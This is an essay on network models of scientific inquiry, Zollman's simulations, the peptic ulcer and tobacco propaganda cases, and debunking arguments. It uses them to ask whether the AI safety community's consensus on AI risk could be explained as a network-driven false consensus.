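| Epistemically opaque how-possibly | Dense communication could cause a false consensus under some conditions or other. | That one can plausibly read the model as a community of inquirers |
| Causal how-possibly | Dense communication could cause a false consensus in a community that meets certain specified conditions. | In addition, what those conditions are |
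| How-actually | Dense communication did cause this community's false consensus. | In addition, that this community meets the conditions |

A result is "epistemically opaque" when its users can't see what it depends on. Šešelja considers Zollman's original finding opaque because it was largely unclear which real communities, if any, resemble the simulated one.

Later studies supplied some of the missing conditions, which she uses to restate the finding as a causal how-possibly explanation. Dense communication could make a community give up the better of two theories too soon if the inquiry is difficult, nothing else maintains a variety of theories, and work on one theory yields no insight into its rivals. Her list ends with "potentially some additional assumptions", so this version is still partly opaque. She says most models fall somewhere between the classes.

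Her scheme may be too generous in one respect. She treats the opaque claim as a claim of logical possibility, and equates that with causal possibility under conditions nobody can yet specify. But the two can differ. The creationists' flood is logically possible, yet it would not have carved the canyon under any conditions. The difference probably doesn't matter for dense communication, because some laboratory groups with many ties did converge too early. But a modeller can't assume that every consistent simulation describes something that could really happen.

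A how-actually explanation would require checking that each condition holds in the AI safety community, and the condition about variety could fail. Torres's phrase "a dangerous cult" suggests people who cling to their views whatever they hear. In Zollman's simulations, stubborn agents keep a densely connected group from settling on a theory too soon, as long as they are stubborn about different theories. If the members of this community are all stubborn about the same theory, their stubbornness explains the consensus better than the density of their ties does, and the critic needs a different model.

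The how-actually claim also requires that what it explains be real. Dense communication can't have caused this community's *false* consensus unless the consensus is false, and the network story can only explain the mistake after someone has shown by other means that the consensus is false.

A critic can avoid this by dropping the word "false" and claiming only that dense communication caused the consensus. That is a reasonable hypothesis to investigate, but it leaves open whether the consensus is true.

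### What can an unvalidated model teach?

Validating a model means checking its inputs, mechanisms and outputs against the real system it represents. In *Highly idealized models of scientific inquiry as conceptual systems*, Pesonen (2024) writes that nobody has used data to validate the current models of scientific inquiry, and that philosophers still disagree about what such models are good for. Some treat them as virtual experiments, which should predict what real communities will do, while others treat them as mathematical thought experiments.

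Calling a model a how-possibly explanation can look like a way to excuse it from validation. Rosenstock and her co-authors suggested reading Zollman's results this way after showing how narrow they were. Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models of Scientific Inquiry?*, reply that possibility is not enough. They borrow a spoof from Paul Pfleiderer, who imagined a model of drinking that includes the pleasant buzz but assumes away liver disease, drink-driving, domestic violence and job loss, and therefore implies that people should drink during all their waking hours.

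Frey and Šešelja object that the possible world in the spoof supports no useful inferences about what would happen in ours if something changed. They don't object to its being merely possible. When a model makes many unrealistic assumptions at once, nobody can tell which of them produced the result. They think Zollman's original model had the same problem, and that it could suggest ideas but couldn't explain anything until someone had tested whether its result held when the assumptions changed.

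By 2022, Šešelja had come to count the untested result as an explanation, though an opaque one. She wrote that such models deserve appreciation even when they have been checked only minimally, because they supply conjectures, start new families of models and help test other models.

Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021), in *The computational philosophy*, start from the purpose of the model. Philosophers have long used imaginary cases to show that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. In 1963, Edmund Gettier used them to show that justified true belief isn't always knowledge. In a similar case, a traveller reads 9:40 on a station departure board that froze last night, and by luck her train does leave at 9:40. Her belief is true and justified, but she doesn't know when her train leaves. This works as a counterexample even if no such station exists.

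Mayo-Wilson and Zollman think that simulations can work in the same way, so a modeller who only wants to show that something is possible often doesn't need to validate the model. For example, they say science policymakers assume that sharing results always helps as long as scientists are honest and want the truth. Zollman's 2007 simulations show that it might not. Even someone who doubts that the simulations are robust still has to ask whether sharing could backfire in the case before her. But Mayo-Wilson and Zollman call validation extremely important in epidemiology, where models guide policy. They add that nobody can wait for it in an emergency such as the early months of COVID-19.

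Anyone who predicts how a social process will unfold relies on some model, usually one that nobody has written down. That includes people who distrust simulations and critics of AI safety. Those who complain that a close-knit community breeds groupthink are already assuming something about how beliefs spread, but in Zollman's model other people can at least inspect the assumptions.

In *Argumentative Landscapes*, Aydinonat, Reijula and Ylikoski (2020) offer a way to sort out this dispute. They regard a model as a device used in an argument. To judge a model, we need to know which argument it belongs to and how it relates to the other models in its family.

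Zollman's model and Pfleiderer's spoof both show that something odd can happen under unrealistic conditions. The spoof refutes nothing, because nobody had ever claimed that constant drinking could never be best. Zollman's model, however, challenges an idea many people have believed, that more communication leads to better beliefs. *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, a blog discussion of idealised models, calls that idea "totally plausible" before citing Zollman against it.

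Later models in the same family still support the claim that dense communication *can* mislead a careful group, under certain conditions, but they do not support the claim that it generally does. Step 1 of the network argument needs only the first claim. Frey and Šešelja's objection applies when someone uses the same simulations to support step 3, because step 3 is a claim about a real community.

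### A label in between

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) want neither label for their model. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* studies how the American tobacco industry kept the public in doubt about the dangers of smoking. The simulated scientists in the model follow the same rules as Zollman's. The model also includes policy makers, who listen to some of the scientists but do no research and start out doubting the better theory. A propagandist sees all the results and passes on to the policy makers only those that favour the worse theory.

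The propagandist never invents or alters results, though a policy maker may count one twice if she hears it from both a scientist and the propagandist. Even so, in many settings the scientists settle on the truth while the policy makers become almost certain of the falsehood. Policy makers who listen to more scientists are harder to fool.

In a footnote, Weatherall and colleagues "explicitly reject" the view that such models provide how-possibly information at best. They say their model provides "how-potentially" information, because it is realistic enough to explore processes that could really occur. They place it on a spectrum between how-possibly models and fully realistic ones.

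They base this on history, particularly the work of Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who used industry documents released in lawsuits in the 1990s. The documents show that the companies selectively promoted favourable research. It is hard to tell from the documents how much difference this made, since smoking was popular anyway, even among doctors and legislators, and the companies also gave money to politicians. The model helps with that question because its users can remove the propagandist and see what changes.

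In Šešelja's terms, this looks like a causal how-possibly explanation with good evidence that one of its main conditions held. The spectrum is also compatible with Verreault-Julien's two forms. A model can be more or less realistic and have stronger or weaker evidence, but anyone who uses it still has to decide whether to assert "p because q" or only that this is possible.

A critic of AI safety currently has only a weak case for calling the network explanation a how-potentially explanation, though a historian of the field could strengthen it. The closest counterpart to the tobacco documents is the study by Ahmed and her colleagues, which offers some support because it describes a real community with close ties and shared institutions. But the tobacco documents record the very activity that the model represents, whereas Ahmed's study doesn't record discouraging results spreading quickly through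 a network and ending research on a better theory.

### What the possibility is good for

The simulations show that good individual reasoning does not guarantee that a group will succeed. This refutes the tempting argument that belief in AI risk must be true because the people who agree on it are intelligent, honest and skilled with probabilities. Critics of the AI safety community are right to insist on this point.

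What it takes to refute the defender depends on what she means by "must". If she means that the truth of the consensus follows logically from the quality of the reasoners, a single consistent counterexample is enough, and no validation is needed. If she means that real groups of such people never go wrong together, the counterexample has to be something real people could do, so the conditions on Šešelja's list become relevant. If she claims only that such groups are usually right, the mere possibility of failure doesn't refute her, and in many settings the simulated groups are usually right too.

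Investigators can also use a how-possibly result to decide what to look for. Frey and Šešelja draw on Petri Ylikoski and Emrah Aydinonat's suggestion that a mechanism of this kind adds an item to the menu of possible explanations for an event. Zollman's item is a specific sequence in which disappointing results reach everyone at once, everyone drops the theory, and no one gathers more evidence about it.

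An investigator could therefore search the history of AI safety for a hypothesis that the community dropped in this way, perhaps the hypothesis that ordinary engineering will keep advanced AI under control. She would check which results discouraged people, how quickly the news spread and whether anyone kept testing. If she found no such episode, this explanation would be doubtful. A general complaint about groupthink is much harder to test, because almost any agreement seems to fit it.

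### Losing the "possibly"

The simulations support the claim that it is possible that the network explains the belief, but the network argument requires that it actually does. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a network that could have produced the belief may not have done so.

Modellers can come close to this error too. In 2001 Alan Kirman and Nicolaas Vriend published a simulation of the Marseille fish market, where buyers are very loyal to particular sellers and prices vary from sale to sale even though the same people meet every day. The simulated traders learned to behave the same way, and Kirman and Vriend wrote that the model "explains both stylized facts". Marchionni and Ylikoski, in *Generative Explanation and Individualism in Agent-Based Simulation*, think this may be an overstatement. The simulation gives what they call a proof of possibility, which shows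 that certain assumptions could produce the pattern but not that they are the only ones that could.

The word "explanation" in "how-possibly explanation" can mislead. Verreault-Julien imagines asking why the financial crisis of 2007–8 happened and being told that bankers' greed possibly caused it. The questioner still doesn't know what caused the crisis. Verreault-Julien leaves open whether how-possibly explanations deserve to be called explanations. The term is also used in different ways. *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* includes a variety that typically aims to identify a mechanism by which something "could be, and was, generated", which is already a claim about what happened.

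James Nguyen made a more sophisticated argument in 2020 that Schelling's model plausibly goes beyond how-possibly explanation. He argued that it reveals something true of actual cities, namely that if the residents of Chicago have even mild preferences about their neighbours, then Chicago is susceptible to segregation, whatever else is going on there. A critic could likewise say that a tightly knit community is susceptible to false consensus, and that this is a fact about the AI safety community today.

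Šešelja objects that Nguyen doesn't say what would justify a claim of susceptibility. Verreault-Julien accepts the claim about cities but denies that it explains how any of them became segregated, because a susceptibility may never take effect. A glass vase is fragile, but if a fire melted it, its fragility doesn't explain the damage. Similarly, the AI safety community could be densely connected, susceptible to false consensus and even mistaken about AI, and the network could still be the wrong explanation, because the members might all have been persuaded by the same book before they met.

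The need to keep the word "possibly" is clearest when there is a rival explanation. Possibly, people in this community believe in AI risk only because of their network, and possibly they believe in it only because they examined the arguments and found them convincing. Both claims can be true, just as several explanations of the Neanderthals' disappearance are possible. Without "possibly" the claims contradict each other, so if a critic could drop the word from the first, a defender could use the same inference to drop it from the second.

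## What has it taken to tie such models to real episodes?

Philosophers who simulate scientific communities often name a historical episode that their model might explain. Šešelja points out that they have usually skipped the checks that would connect the two, such as setting the model's numbers from historical records and comparing its output with what happened. Two episodes have had more attention than most. One is research on peptic ulcers (sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine), which Zollman used as his example in 2010. The other is the tobacco industry's campaign to keep the dangers of smoking in doubt.

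### The story of the ulcer researchers

In Zollman's account, researchers from the 1870s onwards had two competing hypotheses about the cause of ulcers, bacteria and excess stomach acid. Both had some support, since antacids relieved the symptoms and researchers kept finding bacteria in stomachs. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of 1,180 people and reported no bacteria in the lining of their stomachs, but he had used a stain unsuitable for detecting the spiral bacteria. Researchers dropped the bacterial hypothesis and worked on acid for about thirty years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium that causes most ulcers. They won the Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

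This looks very much like a failed run of the simulation, with Palmer's study as the unlucky batch of results. Everyone hears of it and switches to the acid hypothesis, and nobody collects the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. Nobody is dishonest or careless. Zollman concluded that Palmer's study had been "too influential", and that things might have gone better if fewer people had heard of it or if more of them had been too stubborn to believe it.

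### What the medical journals contain

The story came mainly from Warren and Marshall's own later accounts, and philosophers repeated it without checking how many researchers still took bacteria seriously in 1954. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked this in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* by searching PubMed, a database of medical literature, for English-language articles from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcers. They analysed the 162 relevant articles they could obtain, reading the passages around every word containing "bacter" or "spiroch" (spirochetes are spiral bacteria).

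Only four of the 162 articles mentioned bacteria as a possible cause of ulcers, and three of those just listed bacteria among other candidates. The letters "acid" appeared in 145 of the articles. The bacterial hypothesis had apparently lost nearly all its supporters at least a decade before Palmer published.

They also searched PubMed more broadly, including the years after Palmer's study. Of 2,579 articles on peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, ten matched a search for bacteria, compared with thirteen of 3,251 from 1954 to 1964. The share was about 0.4 percent in both periods, but it should have fallen if Palmer had ended an active line of research. These numbers are small, and most of the first ten articles were about something else, such as infections after an ulcer had burst.

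There were many other reasons for the hypothesis to fade. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others couldn't reproduce their results. One of these bacteriologists, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection started around the mouth and recommended surgery to remove its source, which turned out to be dangerous and impractical. From 1943, surgeons could treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, which seemed to work. During the Second World War, ulcers became so common among soldiers that many doctors blamed stress. By then many researchers also thought that ulcers had several causes, so unlike Zollman's agents, they weren't choosing between two options.

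Radomski and colleagues don't claim to know which of these factors mattered most. Their evidence covers only English-language work, mostly American, and begins in 1943, after the decline had already happened. They could not count how many researchers cited Palmer, because citation records for the period are too sparse. A defender of the network explanation could therefore apply it to a period a few decades earlier and suggest that news of the failed attempts to repeat Rosenow's work spread too widely. That is possible, but it is a new hypothesis about different people, and nobody has yet gathered the evidence for it.

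Palmer may also have helped keep the hypothesis unpopular after it had declined. Zollman attributes the cool reception of Warren and Marshall's discovery mainly to the wide acceptance of Palmer's conclusions. Even if Zollman is right, Palmer's influence would explain why the mistake lasted, but not how it began.

Radomski and his co-authors find the traditional story implausible for another reason. In 1940 Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron had warned that the kind of stain Palmer later used was unsuitable, and Palmer cited their paper. If his result had reached a large community that was still working on bacteria, somebody would probably have noticed the problem. A widely read mistake may mislead more people, but more people also have the chance to catch it. Zollman's agents can't catch such a mistake, because they can only add a result to their totals and can't ask whether the experimenter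 used the right stain.

### Fitting the model to the timeline

Dense communication was already a doubtful explanation on the traditional timeline. In *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, Frey and Šešelja adapted Zollman's model so that scientists gradually have more success if they pursue the better theory and less if they pursue the worse one. Every group then eventually reaches the truth, but groups differ in how long they spend on the wrong theory.

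They assumed that researchers had pursued both hypotheses from 1900 or earlier until the 1950s, that everyone had then worked on acid until the 1980s, and that the community had accepted bacteria by the mid-1990s. On this timeline the wrong consensus lasted less than a third of the period. They then counted how many simulated histories fitted the timeline. The count was 21,705 of 309,932 runs (7 percent) for groups connected in a ring and 1,802 of 310,010 (0.6 percent) for fully connected groups. The fully connected groups usually abandoned one of the theories much too early to match half a century of rivalry. Someone who had thought the two networks equally likely should therefore favour the ring by about twelve to one after seeing such a history.

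This calculation relies on the timeline that Radomski and his co-authors later challenged. If hardly anyone was working on bacteria by 1943, the wrong consensus lasted about forty years instead of thirty, and more of the fully connected runs might fit. Each objection weakens the ulcer example, but they can't simply be added together. Frey and Šešelja also call their work only a first step, because they hadn't matched the size of the simulated groups (four to eleven agents) or the length of a round to the real history.

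In a May 2026 talk, *Agent-Based Modeling as a Philosophical Method*, Šešelja concluded that Zollman's model can explain wrong consensus in general but not cases like the ulcer research.

The loss of this example matters because it is hard to replace. In a suitable episode, a community must first have pursued the better hypothesis and then abandoned it, mainly because misleading results had spread widely and not because of dogma or bias. Radomski and his co-authors considered two other famous cases of good ideas that scientists rejected or ignored too soon, Mendel's genetics and continental drift, and thought neither fitted. They say that more often a community splits and the argument continues.

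That doesn't show that the trap is rare. If a community abandoned the better hypothesis and never returned to it, nobody would have put the episode on a list of scientific mistakes. But critics who say that dense networks have led careful researchers to wrong conclusions currently lack a good historical example.

### What the tobacco companies did

The tobacco case is much better documented. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the most widely read publication in the world, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year, researchers reported that mice painted with cigarette tar had developed tumours. Weatherall and colleagues, drawing on Oreskes and Conway's history, describe how the heads of six companies responded by hiring a public relations firm and agreeing to use science to fight the scientific evidence. In 1954 their new research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors,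 journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies, although the companies' own scientists had already linked smoking to disease.

In public the industry said the opposite. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Tobacco Companies Created the Disinformation Playbook* quotes the "Frank Statement" advertisement, in which the industry claimed that critics had blamed tobacco for practically every disease and had dropped the charges one by one "for lack of evidence".

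The documents establish that the companies promoted independent studies that suited them, and that they also paid for their own studies and published only those with favorable results. Weatherall and his co-authors call the first practice selective sharing and the second biased production.

### How real results can mislead

In Weatherall's model, the policy makers learn from some of the scientists and from the propagandist, who sends them every result that makes treatment B look worse than A. B is again the better treatment, but the policy makers start with an average credence of only 0.25 that it is.

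Suppose twenty scientists each try B on ten patients per round, and B's true success rate is 0.55. By chance, about 26 percent of their studies will have fewer than five successes. The propagandist therefore has about five honestly conducted but misleading studies to pass on in each round.

A policy maker who listens to ten of the twenty scientists hears, in an average round, of roughly ten more successes than failures. That evidence alone would raise her credence from 0.25 to 0.71. But the propagandist draws on all twenty scientists, and the studies he selects contain about sixteen more failures than successes. When she counts these too, her credence falls to 0.09. She would have to listen to at least sixteen of the scientists before their results outweighed his selection.

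The simulations show the same pattern. With these settings and the scientists in a ring, the policy makers typically became convinced of the false theory while the scientists were settling on the true one. When Weatherall and his co-authors removed the propagandist, the policy makers lagged only slightly behind the scientists. In a version where policy makers couldn't count the same study twice, the results were similar, but the propagandist had less influence.

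Larger studies are the best protection. If each scientist treated a hundred patients per round instead of ten, only about 13 percent of the studies would mislead, and the policy maker would need to listen to just two of the scientists. A bigger difference between the treatments also helps. With ten patients and a true success rate of 0.7, about 5 percent of studies would mislead. Adding scientists may not help if the policy maker still listens to the same number, because the new scientists also produce misleading results for the propagandist to collect.

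A propagandist who pays for his own research does best to run the smallest studies he can. With enough money for 1,000 patients, he could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so in which B failed. A single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour B, leaving him nothing to publish. But selective sharing of other people's research is often more effective, and it is cheaper because he doesn't have to fund the studies.

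Even journalists who don't mean to deceive can have a milder version of this effect. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way. Weatherall and his co-authors simulated a journalist who reports one study for each side in every round. Policy makers who relied on this journalist still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than those who saw all the studies.

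### How well the model fits the tobacco case

Weatherall and colleagues write that "modeling alone cannot establish that this *did* happen" in the tobacco case. They argue that the model and the historical record together give strong reasons to think the campaign was an important cause of the long delay in regulating tobacco and changing public attitudes.

Šešelja is less impressed, and lists the tobacco model, along with Zollman's, among those that nobody has evaluated against the episode they are supposed to represent. She has a point, because the model's numbers don't come from research on smoking. This could matter a lot, since smoking greatly increases the risk of lung cancer, and in the model a large effect leaves the propagandist few misleading studies to use. On the other hand, Zócalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion* notes that not everyone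 who smokes gets cancer and not everyone with cancer has smoked, so some sound studies will still mislead. The model makes it credible that the campaign worked, but we can't use it to estimate how many years of delay the campaign caused.

The table compares how well each explanation is connected to its episode.

| What the explanation needs | Ulcers | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| The belief was false | Established later, through the discovery of *H. pylori* | Established by medical research |
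| The proposed cause was present | Palmer's misleading study existed, but its influence is in dispute | Company documents record the selective sharing and publication |
| The cause came before the effect | Probably not, since few researchers still pursued bacteria by 1943 | Yes, the campaign came before the long delay in regulation |
| The model's numbers match the episode | Only a rough timeline, now in doubt | No one has matched them |

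Neither model has realistic numbers. The tobacco explanation is stronger because historians had found the cause at work before anyone simulated it. In the ulcer case, philosophers knew that the consensus had been false, but this didn't show why the community had been wrong. They found a mechanism that could have produced the consensus, but it probably wasn't the one that did.

### If we did not know who was right

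A doctor in 1960 who wondered whether to trust the consensus that acid caused ulcers would have seen that nearly all her colleagues accepted it, that a large study had found no bacteria, and that treatments to reduce acid helped her patients. The case for acid still looked good two decades later, when Warren and Marshall proposed a bacterial cause. According to Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*, acid treatments were then healing more than 90 percent of ulcers, compared with about 30 percent for a placebo. The ulcers tended to return when treatment stopped, but that alone did not point to bacteria.

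Learning that ulcer specialists all read the same journals wouldn't help the doctor much, because they would have read the same journals even if they had been right to drop the bacterial hypothesis. Freedberg and Barron's warning about the stain would have been far more useful to her, since it gave a specific reason to doubt Palmer's result.

She could not have found the answer by counting publications either. *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that measures how often medical abstracts mention two things together. By this measure, the link between ulcers and bacteria did not overtake the link between ulcers and stress until 2001, although the US National Institutes of Health had accepted the bacterial explanation in 1994. Such counts, including those by Radomski and his co-authors, show what researchers were working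 on, but not whether they had good reason to ignore bacteria. Šešelja and Christian Straßer argued in 2014, based on the medical evidence available in the 1950s, that the bacterial hypothesis had still deserved attention then.

Suppose the tobacco documents had come out while nobody knew whether smoking was dangerous. They would still have shown that the companies were filtering the evidence, so a policy maker could have discounted the studies they sent her and asked for the rest. But she couldn't have concluded from the filtering alone that smoking causes cancer, since a company with a harmless product might also hide the occasional study that makes it look harmful. She could have learned more from the companies' internal research, because it was evidence about smoking itself.

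People who select evidence can also be right. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, but the tobacco industry's committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, who studied the link, because his work drew attention to causes other than smoking. Likewise, an enthusiast for the bacterial hypothesis in the early 1980s who circulated only the studies that supported it would have behaved exactly like the propagandist in the model while promoting the truth.

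Anyone who assesses belief in AI risk today is in much the same position as the doctor in 1960. No later discovery has shown that the belief is false, so critics can't work backwards from a known mistake as philosophers did with ulcers. They could still look for an equivalent of the tobacco documents, which would be records of people in the AI safety community holding back results that made the danger look smaller. Such records would be a good reason to distrust the community's summaries of the evidence and to look at all the results, including those held back.

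## Does a possible source of error give a reason to doubt the belief?

A critic may accept that nobody has shown that the network's structure caused the AI safety community to go wrong, and still think that the mere chance of it should make members less confident. Philosophers have discussed this kind of challenge at length, mostly about morality and religion, and they disagree about when, if ever, the origin of a belief gives someone a reason to doubt it.

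### What a debunking argument needs

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives such arguments a simple form:

1. Causal premise: X explains why someone believes that p.
2. Epistemic premise: X is an "off-track" process, meaning that it does not track the truth about p.
3. Conclusion: that person's belief that p is unjustified.

The simplest case is someone who settles a question by flipping a coin. Once she realises that the coin is the only reason she believes the answer, she can't reasonably go on believing it.

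The causal premise is more demanding than it looks, because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no objection to relativity. Kahane therefore requires that the off-track cause leave no room for anything that does track the truth. He discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx got his ideas about alienation from a painful skin disease. Even if Marx did, the disease may only have drawn his attention to something he had other reasons to believe, or led him to look for good reasons, which then sustained the belief. A network can work in the same way. If a student first hears about AI risk from her flatmates and then spends three years on the technical literature, her flatmates may explain only why she took an interest in the question, and her answer may come from her reading.

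The epistemic premise is also a problem for the network argument, because forming a belief through dense communication is not much like forming it by flipping a coin. Most of Zollman's fully connected groups found the better treatment. A critic who relies on his simulations can say that the process is prone to error, but that is a reason to hold the belief with less confidence, not to abandon it.

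In the opening example of *You just believe that because* (White 2010), White believes that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both causes his belief and gives him grounds for it. So if someone tells an AI safety researcher "you just believe that because your colleagues showed you some arguments", this is an objection only if "just" means that the arguments caused the belief without giving grounds for it.

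### When an accident of biography matters

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction (roughly, between statements true by meaning alone and statements whose truth depends on how the world is). Those trained at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

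In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) uses his case to ask which influences of this kind should worry us. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought none should, because someone with good reasons for a belief can count herself lucky that her upbringing led her to it. Vavova replies that if you learn that a hypnotist made you believe Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt that belief, even though facts about hypnosis are not facts about Maine.

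In her main example, a volunteer in an experiment watches a short video, reads some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, and becomes convinced that the therapy works. The experimenters later write to tell her that half the volunteers saw a video with subliminal cues that made them misread the data, and that everyone in that half was convinced. They won't tell her which half she was in.

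The volunteer can't reassure herself by reasoning that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she must therefore have been in the lucky half. The experimenter can say that she herself was lucky not to be primed. It is possible that someone primed her too, but she has no evidence that it is likely, whereas the volunteer has evidence that the chance is one in two.

Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. "Mistaken" covers being unreliable or overconfident as well as wrong.

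By this test, Cohen plausibly had a reason to doubt his belief. He considered the two universities equally good, yet their graduates disagreed, so one group was wrong and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard's. An AI researcher could be in a similar position if equally able people who know the same arguments mostly believe in AI risk inside the safety community and mostly reject it elsewhere. But Cohen chose Oxford more or less on a whim, not because of his views about the distinction, whereas many people join the AI safety community because they already find the arguments convincing. For them, the correlation between membership and belief shows little about how membership affects belief.

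### Why a bare possibility is not enough

A stricter principle would require people to lower their confidence unless they have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. White suspects that worries like Cohen's rest on a principle like this, and he distrusts it because sceptics have long used it to attack all knowledge. Vavova rejects it because it treats possible errors and probable ones alike. If a friend remarks that you might be a brain in a vat, that should trouble you much less than if he confesses that he owns the equipment and flipped a coin to decide whether to use it on you.

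If the mere possibility of error were enough to cast doubt on a belief, the network argument would apply to almost everything people learn from others. Zollman's agents could represent any group whose members share results, including cardiologists, climate scientists and historians. Most of us believe that smoking causes cancer because experts say so, and those experts read the same journals and train one another. The argument would also apply to itself, because the philosophers who simulate scientific communities are a small group who build on one another's models, and the critic learned about the Zollman effect from them.

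### What if nobody can rule it out?

The critic's best reply is that the members of a community usually can't tell whether their own network is doing harm. Rosenstock and colleagues write that it is impractical, "and usually impossible", for a community to know which sort of situation it is in. A failed group in the simulations wouldn't notice a problem, because its members all agree and have all updated correctly on the evidence they saw. The critic can add that this is an ordinary kind of error with a known mechanism, unlike being a brain in a vat, and that members who can't rule it out should take it seriously.

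Much of this is right. A member can't dismiss the worry by saying that AI really is dangerous and her community was lucky to notice, because that is how the volunteer reasoned about pet therapy. Clear evidence is also scarce, and the community was small for many years, which suggests that it is at more risk than an average field. Anyone can establish these facts without taking a view on AI, so they are independent in Vavova's sense.

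But being unable to rule something out is not evidence that it is likely. The members also can't rule out that their network is harmless or helpful. Rosenstock and her co-authors argue that, because of our ignorance of real communities, we can't use the models to advise any particular community on how to organise itself. It is hard to see how the same ignorance could support a judgment against one of those communities.

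The critic also needs to know the direction of the error. Vavova points out that people can't in general correct for a bad influence without knowing how it has affected them. If your bathroom scales may be faulty and you don't know whether they read high or low, you should be less sure of your weight, but you have no reason to think you are heavier than they show. The lasting error in Zollman's model is to drop a new hypothesis too soon, so a community member who counts AI risk as the new hypothesis should perhaps worry that her community underestimates the risk.

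*On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi 2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief gives someone cause for worry but doesn't justify giving it up. Yarandi thinks she then has a practical reason to do something about the worry. For a member of the AI safety community, an obvious step would be to ask capable people outside it to look for mistakes in the arguments she relies on.

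### Putting numbers on the doubt

The size of the discount depends on the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is the community's consensus, and the claim is that advanced AI carries a serious chance of catastrophe. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose an outsider gives the claim a credence of 0.10, based on everything she knows apart from the consensus. She thinks the community would have a 0.9 chance of reaching its consensus if the claim were true and a 0.3 chance if it were false. The Bayes factor is 0.9/0.3, or 3. Her odds therefore rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a credence of 0.25.

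Now suppose there is a chance q that the community's network would have produced the consensus with probability 0.9 whether the claim is true or false. If the claim is false, the probability of the consensus is then 0.3 × (1 − q) + 0.9 × q.

| Chance (q) that the network would have produced the consensus anyway | Probability of consensus if the claim is false | Bayes factor | Outsider's credence |
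|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 1 percent | 0.306 | 2.9 | 0.246 |
| 10 percent | 0.36 | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 50 percent | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 100 percent | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 |

If the outsider thinks the chance is 1 percent, she can more or less ignore it. If she thinks it is 50 percent, as it was for the volunteer, the consensus loses over two thirds of its effect on her credence. So the critic's reply deserves very little weight unless the critic can show that the harmful conditions are reasonably likely, not just possible.

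Even a complete debunking, shown in the last row, only returns the outsider to 0.10, where she started. Someone who started at 0.5 would return to 0.5. As Kahane puts it, debunking arguments are "purely negative". To lower the outsider's confidence below 0.10, the critic would have to show that the community was *more* likely to reach this consensus if the claim was false than if it was true.

Because B is always the better theory in Zollman's simulations, his results give only one of the two probabilities, which is how often groups settle on A when B is better (10 to 20 percent of runs with six agents). The other probability, how often they settle on A when A is better, is practically 100 percent in his model, so a consensus on A is five to ten times as probable when A is better as when B is better.

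The simulations by Jonard and his colleagues allow a similar calculation, because their agents have no reason to treat either option as the familiar one. Their dense groups of 48 were right in about three quarters of runs. By symmetry, such a group would agree on a given theory about three quarters of the time if it were true and about a quarter of the time if it were false, so the Bayes factor is about 3. A consensus in these models is therefore still fairly good evidence for that theory, even when the network is dense. It would be wrong to apply these Bayes factors to the AI safety community, but a critic who bases her case on the simulations should accept this result along with the others.

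### When one more believer adds evidence

Defenders of belief in AI risk may point to how many capable people hold it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks when a novice should give weight to such numbers. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The agreement of a thousand followers gives the novice no more evidence than the guru's belief alone.

Goldman proves this with Bayes factors. Let H be the claim in dispute, and suppose that X and Y both believe it. The Bayes factor for the two beliefs together is the product of two fractions:

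P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

× P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

If Y is a blind follower, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same holds if Y follows X only 80 or 40 percent of the time, as long as the percentage is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement is extra evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. That can happen if Y investigates separately, or if Y listens to X's reasons and tests them against objections.

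The logic exam in Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, shows how much the checking can matter. Combine two versions of his example, and suppose that Beth gets five out of six such problems right and that her answer is as likely to be right as wrong if you know nothing about her. Once you see her answer, the odds that it is right are 5 to 1. Chad has the same answer:

- If he copied it blindly, the odds stay at 5 to 1.
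- If he copied it but checked it, with a 50 percent chance of catching a mistake and no chance of spoiling a correct answer, the odds rise to 10 to 1.
- If he worked alone and is as good as Beth, they rise to 25 to 1.

A researcher who learned about AI risk from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* could be in any of these positions. The value of her agreement depends on how likely she would have been to find a flaw in the book, if it had one, and change her mind.

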